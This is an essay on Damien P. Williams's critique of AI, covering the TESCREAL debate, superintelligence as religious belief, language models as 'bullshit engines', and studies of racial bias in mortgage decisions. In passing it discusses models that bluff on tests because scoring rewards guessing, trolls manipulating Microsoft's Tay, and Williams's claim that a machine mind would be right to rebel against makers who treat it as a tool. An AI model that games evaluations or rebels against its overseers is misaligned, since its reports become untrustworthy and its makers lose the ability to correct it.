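# Damien P. Williams on AGI, existential risk and the TESCREAL ideologies

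## Who Williams is, what TESCREAL means, and what he has said about it

Damien Patrick Williams is an assistant professor of philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. According to his former Virginia Tech page, *Damien Patrick Williams*, he earned a master's degree in philosophy and religious studies in 2008. He later earned a doctorate at Virginia Tech in science, technology and society, a field that studies how society and technology shape each other. According to UNC Charlotte's *Damien Williams*, he researches how human values, social structures and religious beliefs affect algorithms, machine intelligence and biotechnology, with a focus on the knowledge and experience of marginalised people. The titles on his *Publications* page (2024) cover facial recognition and the surveillance of Black people, cyborgs and disability, Buddhism and machine consciousness,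 and chatbot bias.

Williams argues that the companies building AI oversell it and build prejudice into it. His work overlaps with a better-known critique by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who argue that the race to build superhuman machines grew out of a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The two critiques rest on different evidence, so accepting one does not mean accepting the other.

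### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*). Google DeepMind has published a scale of AGI levels. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the term contested and argue against making AGI the goal of AI research.

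An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The second category includes outcomes that need not kill anyone. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the example of a lasting dystopia like that of *1984*. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, credits the term "existential risk" to Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

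Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, or the key one. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, uses the weaker wording in his definition, which *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes: "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Torres, who spent years in the movement before leaving it, describes a much stronger version in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru. In that version, the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future.

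The stronger version rests on a calculation. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the reachable universe, compared with 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty today. If an action raised the chance of that future by one in 10<sup>40</sup>, it would add 10<sup>18</sup> expected lives, more than a hundred million times the Earth's present population. Anyone who accepts both the estimate and the multiplication will conclude that almost nothing done for living people would do as much expected good, but many people who call the long-term future "a key priority" accept neither.

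### The argument from eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in the journal First Monday in 2024. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the acronym began as a convenience, because while drafting they kept listing several movements after each person's name. Torres described Bostrom, for example, as a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement of the 1990s, expected the singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. The acronym's seven parts are as follows.

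| Ideology | Central idea | Origin or leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human beings | A movement since the late 1980s, with older roots |
| Extropianism | Humans should settle space and become, or create, "posthuman" minds | Max More's Extropy Institute, early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An AI that improves itself will soon far surpass humans | Believers in a coming "singularity" |
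| Cosmism | Intelligent beings should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel, after Russian thinkers of the 19th century |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and hold truer beliefs | Eliezer Yudkowsky's online community |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reason should guide efforts to do the most good | Toby Ord and William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | The long-term future is a key moral priority | The word dates from 2017 |

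Torres considers transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the ideology that combines its themes into a single vision of what the future should be.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that Gebru and Torres divide modern eugenics into two waves. The first grew out of Francis Galton's work after Darwin. Its followers wanted people with favoured traits to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer, so that the population would change over generations. Second-wave eugenicists, who appeared in the 1990s, hoped to use genetic engineering and biotechnology to make comparable changes within one generation. Transhumanism draws on both waves. Eugenicists of the early and middle twentieth century, including the biologist Julian Huxley, developed it, and the modern movement then adopted the newer methods.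 Torres adds that the older eugenicists hoped to perfect the human stock, while transhumanists hope to go beyond it and create a superior posthuman species.

Jaiswal lists four properties that Gebru and Torres find across the TESCREAL ideologies. One is their common roots and overlapping membership. Another is a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, which makes them resemble a religion. A third is discriminatory attitudes, for which Gebru and Torres cite statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. The fourth is funding from present and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who have together put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies.

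In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru places Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, in the bundle and names Musk and Thiel as early funders of the company. After Google bought DeepMind, people from the same circles started OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires in the bundle, most of it from Bankman-Fried. Goertzel is a more direct link, since he co-edited the first book on AGI, in 2007, and, according to Gebru, wanted AGI in order to create posthuman beings. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015.

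This evidence is good on who founded and funded the companies but weaker on why the race to build AGI continues. A company can pursue AGI because investors expect it to make money, and Microsoft could invest in OpenAI without holding any view about posthumans. Gebru herself observes that the ideology suits large corporations and the very rich.

In the last part of the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for what a system meant to do anything should and should not do, because it has no specified use to test against. They call such systems "unscoped" and therefore unsafe. They also criticize the environmental damage from very large models, the mistreatment of workers and users, and the use of "safety" language to evade accountability for existing harm. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and to give up on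 building what the paper calls a presumably all-knowing system.

That remedy does not depend on the history. If nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose, that is true whether or not AGI research has roots in eugenics. The history could also be accurate even if general systems turn out to be testable, so refuting one part of the paper does not refute the other.

### Does the label join people who disagree?

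Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, grants that the TESCREAL label is useful for identifying assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to end in human extinction, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity may spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who quarrel constantly but share a belief in elections that a medieval peasant would notice.

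Brennan, who is mainly responding to Torres, objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan also argues that members of these movements do not act on arguments from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Philosophers among them treat such arguments as paradoxes to be solved. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that mostly help people later. People who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100, and they do not justify their work by a one-in-a-billion chance.

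This last point seriously weakens the idea that longtermism drives concern about extinction. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone within thirty years has reason enough to object on behalf of people already alive. Brennan goes further and concludes that the disagreement with Torres on priorities is about facts and hardly about philosophy. That seems too strong. Two people who assign extinction the same small probability could still disagree sharply about how much present welfare to give up to reduce it, and their answers would depend on how much weight they give to the unborn.

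David Wood, a transhumanist author and former smartphone executive, offers himself as a counterexample to the idea that people accept the whole TESCREAL bundle. His article *Against Contractionism*, in Mindplex Magazine, responds to *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview in which Sirius asked Torres how many people accept all of the ideologies. Wood calls himself "a T but not an L", meaning a transhumanist but not a longtermist. He cares about catastrophes that would kill people now living, and rejects the idea that vast numbers of future people can outweigh those alive today. He uses "contractionism" for the habit of blaming every transhumanist for the worst views of some, which he argues is like treating every atheist as a murderer because of Stalin.

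Wood rejects longtermism, so anyone who inferred it from his transhumanism would have been wrong. But he calls himself a singularitarian and sums up his outlook as a choice between global destruction and a "paradise-like sustainable superabundance", which is close to the pairing of apocalypse and utopia that Gebru and Torres describe. He also claims that longtermist ideas do not guide daily decisions in Silicon Valley, but he bases this on his own acquaintance with people there, and the claim would need better evidence.

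Gebru and Torres had given much of their answer before these exchanges. They accept that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views. Globaia, an educational site built on the paper, repeats the caveat and adds that many people working on AI don't realise how close they are to the bundle. The thesis is about what started the AGI race, and it doesn't require programmers to share a creed. Torres holds that "doomers" and "accelerationists" differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres on effective altruists and effective accelerationists, the faction that wants AI built as fast as possible: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky and his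 co-author Nate Soares, and reads their warnings about AI as cover for a transhumanist programme.

Independent historical evidence gives some support to the claim of overlap. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, reports that Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Yudkowsky had posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement its name. Crary is a critic of these movements, but the dates can be checked. The cautious phrase "distinct but overlapping communities", from *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), fits the evidence best. It justifies statements about a milieu, its funding and its common assumptions, but not conclusions about what a given member believes, let alone whether that member shares the prejudices of Galton's followers. Scholars still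 use the stronger reading. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, builds on it to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and marginalised people.

### What Williams has said

No direct statement by Williams on TESCREAL, longtermism or existential risk has come to light, though he may have made one in passing in his many talks and podcast interviews. These terms are absent from the texts where one would most expect them: his 2026 chapter "On Bullshit Engines' Politics", his 2023 article "Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…" and the front page of his blog. No title on his publication list, which he updated in February 2026, contains them either. When a reporter asked him about AI scepticism in 2025, he said that fluent answers are of little use if nobody can trust them, according to UNC Charlotte's *Damien Williams interviewed for ‘Is AI Worth It?’*. That November,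 Williams (2025) predicted on Bluesky that the end of the AI "bubble" would be a nightmare, which is a worry about money and infrastructure.

Williams does make related criticisms in the blog post *Failures of “AI” Promise*, where he writes of "eugenicist, fascist, and generally bigoted tendencies" embedded in AI and accuses its makers of believing their own hype. The post also reprints a comic dialogue from his 2022 dissertation in which Ray Kurzweil, "Tech Bros" and the Pentagon's research agency look forward to the singularity and uploaded minds. A character named Timnit Gebru objects to the contents and design of the models, but it is "Some STS Theorists", scholars in Williams's own field, who remark that it is all "a little eugenics-y". Williams had thus put his suspicion of a link to eugenics in writing two years before the First Monday paper, though without its genealogy of movements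 and donors.

The proposed remedies differ too. Gebru and Torres want narrow systems with defined tasks. Williams, in the same post, asks for regulation, public education about how the models work, and systems founded on meaningful consent and sustainability, but he does not require the systems to be narrow. Brennan's and Wood's objections therefore don't apply to him. Williams may be wrong about eugenic values in AI, but any such error would not come from treating Yudkowsky and Andreessen as members of one movement.

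## Superintelligence as religious belief, and the charge of eugenics

*Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…* argues that religious and magical ideas helped set the aims of AI research and still guide it. Williams begins with the researchers of the 1940s to 1960s, who wanted machines that think like human minds. Some built feedback systems that imitated nature without copying it, while others designed digital computers to emulate the brain. He says neither camp thought that a body, emotions or a life among other people mattered to intelligence. They wanted a pure intellect that would carry out its makers' will at the speed of light, a being that religions already called an angel.

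This history is slightly oversimplified. Williams cites Elizabeth Wilson's book *Affect and Artificial Intelligence* for it, but Wilson argues that early researchers were more interested in emotion than later writers assumed. Williams's argument can still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that disembodied reasoning was the dominant ideal.

### Djinn and curses

Williams thinks the researchers hoped for angels and got something closer to djinn, the shape-shifting spirits of smokeless fire in Islamic tradition. In one group of stories, King Solomon binds the king of the djinn with the names of God, which a djinni cannot defy, and makes him serve. Some people believe captive djinn twist their captors' wishes out of revenge, but Williams suggests the djinn may be sincere. A being made of passion would grant a wish as fully as it would want its own granted, and might not understand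 how anyone could make a wish without knowing what they were asking for. AI systems that seem to disobey us may likewise be doing what we taught them "too well".

In *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency*, the dissertation from which he adapted the article, Williams (2022) applies the image of a trapped djinni to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Within hours of its release, internet trolls had gotten Tay to post racist, antisemitic and transphobic messages. Williams was surprised only that other people were surprised. He argues that a djinni that knew humans only through the orders of the wizards who trapped it would expect everyone else to treat it the same way.

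The image of a wish faithfully granted is a good answer to anyone who blames the machine, but it is less useful for finding out what went wrong, because it treats every bad output the same way, whether the source was a designer's prejudice, a careless feature or a hostile user. Some of Tay's messages were new combinations of what users had fed it, while others came from a "repeat after me" function that let anyone dictate a post. Removing that function would have stopped only the dictated posts.

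Williams defines magic broadly enough to include advertising and political branding, because they use words and symbols to change what people believe and do. By this definition, AI companies practise magic when they avoid responsibility for their systems' results by calling their data objective and crediting the systems with almost indescribable powers. Most of the people affected have not agreed to this, and Williams notes that magic performed on someone against their will is called a "curse". He distinguishes the companies' secrecy from that of people who hid their religious practices to escape persecution or death.

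The complaint about consent doesn't depend on comparing computers to spirits, since a program that secretly rejects job applicants is objectionable with or without the comparison. The religious vocabulary does add a possible explanation of why people defer to machines. In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, Williams (2026) gives the example of "the Gospel", a system that the Israeli military uses to select targets in Gaza and Lebanon. He argues that such a name suggests infallibility, even to atheists. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence that officers trust the system more because of its name. An experiment could test this by giving analysts the same recommendations under a religious name and a neutral one.

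### The dialogue and Roko's Basilisk

The dissertation's comic appendix is an imagined conversation that starts with Descartes in 1637. Its running joke is that technologists restate religious ideas in technical language and then deny having done so. The mathematician John von Neumann says that technology is changing fast, and proposes slowing down before the change passes beyond human control, at "a singularity, if you will". Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicts that the number of transistors on a circuit will grow from 64 to 65,000 in ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil combines these ideas and announces that our minds will become "digitally uploaded immortal cyborg AI Gods". The "Tech Bros" agree, but prefer the term "artificial super intelligences" to "Gods".

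The Tech Bros promise what von Neumann warned about, and they drop only the religious word. The caricature of Kurzweil is fairly accurate. In a 2005 passage that Williams quotes, Kurzweil predicts the singularity in 2045 and expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

The Tech Bros then declare that a superintelligence almost certainly exists already and hates you, so you should try to build it, or never think about it, "just in case". This is a joke about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum. It is named after the mythical basilisk, whose gaze is dangerous to meet. In it, a future superintelligence wants to have come into existence as early as possible. It cannot change the past, but people in the past can foresee what it might do. So it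 adopts a policy of punishing everyone who knew that it might exist and did not help to build it, if necessary by tormenting simulated copies of them. The threat works only on people who have thought of it, so hearing the argument is itself dangerous.

Williams has the philosophers of religion ask one another, "Did they just Pascal's Wager Anselm's Ontological Argument, but computers?" Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The Basilisk argument replaces the promise of heaven with the threat of torture, and faith with work on AI. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive, and argued that God must exist in reality because a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind. The Tech Bros similarly infer the existence of a supreme mind from the idea of one.

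The comparison with Pascal fits well, but so does a standard objection to his wager. One can equally imagine a superintelligence that punishes the people who *did* build it, so the two threats give opposite reasons for acting. The comparison with Anselm fits less well, because the Tech Bros base "almost certain" on the idea that we probably live in a computer simulation, which is an argument about probability, not about the definition of a supreme being. The Basilisk also has a weakness of its own, in that the machine would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed.

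Williams had already examined the Basilisk in a 2017 talk, *Are You Being Watched?*, alongside the television series *Person of Interest*. More recently, Kwiatkowski's *Punished by the Future* describes it as a dark mirror of Silicon Valley's utopian hopes, in which online communities ritually surrender human agency to an algorithm. That seems right, but the usual fear of AI doesn't depend on the Basilisk. People who worry about extinction mostly expect a machine to harm us because its aims are wrong, whether or not we helped to build it, so the Basilisk's bad theology is little evidence against their forecast.

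In the dialogue, the general public asks whether anyone really believes all this, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Facebook reply, "Which answer will make you give us more money?" This exchange also complicates the charge of religion, because a company can talk about superintelligence to attract investors without believing in it.

### Eugenics and the measurement of minds

In the dialogue, disabled people, trans people, people of colour and women ask whether the prosthetics, medicines and technical systems they depend on make them cyborgs too. Kurzweil, the Tech Bros and the Pentagon's research agency answer, "Not like that." The same prejudice later leads theorists to call both the technical and the religious parts of the project "a little eugenics-y". They then ask whether anyone has sought out disabled people who work in the field.

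Gebru and Torres make their case by tracing a genealogy of movements and donors. Williams says the full history linking eugenics to transhumanism is beyond the scope of his dissertation, and he relies on the scholar Joshua Earle for it. His own argument is mainly about measurement. American eugenicists believed there was a right kind of person and used intelligence tests and theories of heredity to identify those they considered the wrong kind. State fairs held "Better Baby" and "Fitter Family" competitions, and institutions sterilised people against their will. Williams reproduces a 1923 drawing of eugenics as a tree whose roots include genetics, statistics and "mental testing".

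Williams thinks AI research inherited the belief that there is a right kind of mind. Kurzweil's "one billion times" comparison makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity. In the Turing test, a machine succeeds if a person cannot tell its messages from a human's, which makes one kind of conversation the mark of thought. Williams also reads transhumanism in religious terms, as an attempt to regain Eden or become godlike, and argues that ideals of the perfected human have served to exclude, oppress and even kill people who do not fit them.

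Transhumanists can reply that eugenic governments used force, whereas they want people to choose their own enhancements. Williams's partial answer is that engineers often design exoskeletons and other devices for disabled people without asking whether those people want them, so the choices available already reflect somebody else's idea of a defect. But he also stretches the word "eugenics", moving in one passage from forced sterilisation to abortions after prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome in Iceland and the Netherlands. A critic may object to both, but state compulsion is a separate wrong and the source of much of the horror people feel at the word "eugenics".

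Brennan's point against Torres, that many disabled people would die without technology such as ventilators, also applies here. Williams can accept it, because he regards disabled people as those with the most experience of living with machines and wants them to direct the work. Rua Williams, whom the dissertation cites, has since made a related argument in a book, which Quinn (2026) reviews in *Disabling Intelligences*. The book argues that AI systems drive discrimination and social stratification.

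### Scare quotes and the tests of 2026

Williams puts "AI" in quotation marks partly because of the history of ranking people. He argues that the term carries assumptions about what intelligence is and who can have it, though nobody has agreed on the criteria. He also objects to "artificial", since anything that can really think is not thinking falsely. He thinks the vagueness helps companies sell their products, and cites the Georgetown Center on Privacy and Technology, which stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 2022 because they mislead the public. Williams now calls "AI" a marketing tool that refers to nothing "real or concrete".

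Despite the quotation marks, Williams considers machine minds possible. In his 2022 dissertation, he warns that people might create one by accident. He argues that such a mind would deserve respect, would probably be very prejudiced, and would be right to rebel if its makers treated it as a tool. So he also describes a dangerous machine, but he blames the people who taught and enslaved it.

The founders of DeepMind have since offered more definite criteria for AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In his proposed "Einstein Test", a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", by which he has meant a system that can do the cognitive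 tasks people typically can. In November he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to the news site Digg.

These criteria differ widely. Almost no human could pass the Einstein Test, so a machine might meet Legg's standard and still fail it. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement specified a definition or a test. Hassabis, by contrast, expects AGI within two to three years. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted.

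Williams is therefore right that the label settles very little, but it may still refer to something real. The AGI Society compares Astra with tests researchers have proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The gap shows how much a score can depend on the set-up, but both scores measure the system's actual performance.

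Williams also concludes that, because there is no single right kind of mind, no single test of minds can be free of prejudice. That is a good reason not to use a test to decide who counts as a person, but a much weaker objection to testing whether a machine can solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

### What a belief's origins can show

A belief can resemble a religion, or descend from eugenics, and still be true. Statistics, for example, is one of the roots in the 1923 drawing, and Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the mathematics of correlation partly to study heredity for eugenic purposes. The mathematics is still sound, and researchers now use statistics to measure the racial and gender bias that Williams writes about.

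Torres's version of the religion charge is that TESCREAL is "a new, secular religion" whose followers mean to build heaven themselves. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Brennan is in favour of religion if working together for a better world is enough to make a community one.

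This works against anyone who uses "religion" as an insult, but Williams does not use it that way. He rejects the old theory that societies advance from magic through religion to science, and calls it a product of colonialism. In the foreword to his dissertation, he says that all knowledge, including science, eventually rests on a circular justification that amounts to "Because". On that view, believers in superintelligence are no more religious than anybody else. Williams objects when people deny having articles of faith, because others then cannot examine whose values those articles reflect.

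A belief's origins can still weaken the case for it when little else supports it. Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the Basilisk are open to that kind of doubt. The claim that machines will soon match people at most mental work is less open to it, because anyone can check the claim against what the machines do, as the ARC-AGI-3 results illustrate. Williams's history cannot show that this forecast is wrong.

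The Einstein Test is better evidence of whose interests shaped the question, because it takes a celebrated physicist's greatest discovery as the measure of a mind. Williams opens his dissertation with questions that draw on other kinds of knowledge, about how you walk home and where your keys are, what you do when a police officer pulls you over, and how long you can stand. People who have had to learn those answers might have asked for different machines. Google DeepMind, which says AGI is close, is also hosting discussion of what should follow it. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes the company's new institute, set up to debate safety and how to give everyone a stake in the growth AI brings.

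Brennan concedes part of this and wants to hear more from people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16". Wider participation could change what researchers build and which dangers they study first. But a machine that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would have the same abilities and pose the same dangers no matter who chose that test.

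## Why he calls language models bullshit engines and rejects the usual account of alignment

In "On Bullshit Engines' Politics", Williams bases his argument on how language models work as well as on where the idea of thinking machines came from. He claims that a model produces whatever answer people are most likely to accept, whether or not it is true. He also claims that AI already shares human values, many of them bad, and that people who worry about machines with alien values have misunderstood the problem.

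### Frankfurt and the acceptable answer

Williams takes his definition of bullshit from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. An honest speaker tries to say what is true, and may get it wrong. A liar also has to keep track of what he believes is true, so that he can lead people away from it. A bullshitter wants to tell a good story and doesn't care whether it matches the facts.

A language model learns statistical associations between words from enormous amounts of text. Developers then have people mark its answers as right or wrong, which pushes it towards answers that people approve of. The result is what *Failures of “AI” Promise* calls an "answer-shaped something". The model produces true answers in the same way as false ones. Williams dislikes the word "hallucination" for the false ones because these models are always fabricating. He accepts that developers can make false answers rarer, but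 says they can never eliminate them, and that the heads of Google, Apple and OpenAI have admitted this.

He once asked Google's chatbot Bard for ten wild mushrooms to forage, with recipes. Bard got some right but described some toxic species as edible and added tasting notes. An acceptable answer will do for a bedtime story about geese, but a family that eats the wrong mushroom may die, and they can't tell from the tone of the answer that it is wrong.

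That is a good reason not to use a chatbot to decide which wild mushrooms are safe to eat. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rely on it because its reading rises and falls with the temperature. We can't infer how often a system will be wrong from its indifference to truth. That depends on how closely the acceptable answers match the true ones, which in turn depends on who or what decides which answers are acceptable.

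### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The paper first proves that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, would produce errors even if the text contained none.

The proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the second task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The two error rates are then related as follows:

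error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. In the case of birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern in the text reveals a stranger's birthday, so the model is bad at telling true birthdays from false ones and must also write false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

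Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam, and want the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

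Much of this agrees with Williams. A bluffing student is close to Frankfurt's bullshitter, and the tests reward bluffing. Kalai and colleagues differ from Williams on what causes the problem and whether it is permanent. Williams blames the transformer, the design behind current language models, but their proof doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting the next word. They also point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would be useless, but it shows that a system can be indifferent to truth without fabricating anything. They cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was correct, so the same process may produce true and false answers and still leave signs that distinguish them.

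The two sides hold similar positions in practice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, calls the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5. Williams had already accepted that the rate could fall. His claim that it can never reach zero may be right for any system that has to answer every question, but he gives no reason why a system could not learn to decline questions it is likely to get wrong.

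### Proofs and forecasts

Williams's blog post begins with research on chatbots that try to change voters' minds, in which the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate. People can easily accept false claims. False claims can't gain acceptance in the same way in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

In 2026, AI systems produced new mathematical proofs that passed this kind of check. Lean rejects any invalid step, however plausible it looks, so these proofs are sound even if the system that wrote them had no concern for truth.

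These results also count against another claim in the chapter. Williams argues that every AI system learns from the past and that such systems are "fundamentally not suited" to telling us what might be, including how things might be tomorrow and how they ought to be in ten years. The proofs show that a system trained on old text can produce something that was not in that text.

Forecasting tests Williams's claim about the future more directly. He was wrong to think that machines can't forecast because they have only the past to learn from. People, too, can learn only from the past, and in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that people also enter.

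The contest does not test his claims about how things ought to be. Neither a person nor a machine can determine what people should do just from a record of what they have done. He worries about institutions confusing the two, as when a bank treats its past lending as a guide to who deserves a loan.

"Bullshit engine" can therefore be a fair description of a very capable system, because a machine can be good at mathematics or prediction without any concern for truth. The name is no reassurance to someone who fears powerful AI. Williams's warning applies best to the many questions for which there is no ready way to check the system's answer, such as whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

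### Winner's bridges and the values in the data

The chapter's argument about values comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artefacts have politics. Winner's famous example is Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks and built parkway overpasses too low for buses. This made it hard for poor New Yorkers, many of them Black or Puerto Rican, to reach the beach, because they often had no car. Robert Caro, his biographer, documents Moses's racism.

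Critics have replied that buses could take other routes, and that Moses may not have intended to keep anyone out. Williams answers that people build their values into things "consciously or unconsciously", so Winner's argument doesn't depend on a bigoted plan. That is reasonable, but it makes values harder to identify. If they can enter a design unintentionally, a harmful effect might come from prejudice or might be an accident that expresses nobody's values.

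Williams traces the prejudice in language models to their training data. Researchers needed large amounts of natural conversation, and the Enron Corpus was free. It contains more than 600,000 emails by 158 employees of the bankrupt energy company, some with slurs, sexual stereotypes and ratings of women's pictures. In early systems that mapped words by association, "woman" ended up near "nurse" and far from "CEO". Later models learned from the internet, which includes the output of older models, and Williams thinks the same prejudices return each time.

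Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Williams argues that AI is in step with "very, very human" values that are poorly examined and often terrible, among them racism, ableism, efficiency and control, so the problem "is not and never has been" that AI is out of step with human values. He adds that nobody can "Technofix" a problem of values.

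### The mortgage study

One of his examples is a test of mortgage decisions. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real American loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790, with everything else unchanged. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

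The model approved 91% of the 6,000 applications, but it was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve a Black applicant than an otherwise identical white one. Since the groups were the same size, it approved roughly 95% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants. A credit score 61 points higher raised the approval rate by 4.3 points on average, so the label "Black" lowered an applicant's chance of approval as much as losing about 120 points of credit score (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61). Black applicants also got interest rates 0.35 points higher.

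The wider gap Williams quotes, 95% against less than 80%, is for applicants with low credit scores. Other models varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both.

Bowen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on GPT-4 Turbo, adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

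Williams leaves this out, although the title of the study he cites mentions "mitigating" the disparity. The result counts against the view that technical changes cannot help. It also fits an idea from his own chapter, that a design makes some uses easier than others but people can push against it. Somebody still had to measure the disparity and decide it was wrong before the sentence could help.

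In an updated version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) replaced the applicants' racial labels with names associated with Black or white Americans, and the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points. They do not present their sentence as a fix for every setting. All eight models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are evidence about older models.

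### What newer models do

Recent tests had different results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications they compared were identical except for the names. None of the 36 planned racial comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They warn that this does not prove the models are fair, because names are a weak signal of race and their lending test could have missed a small penalty in rankings.

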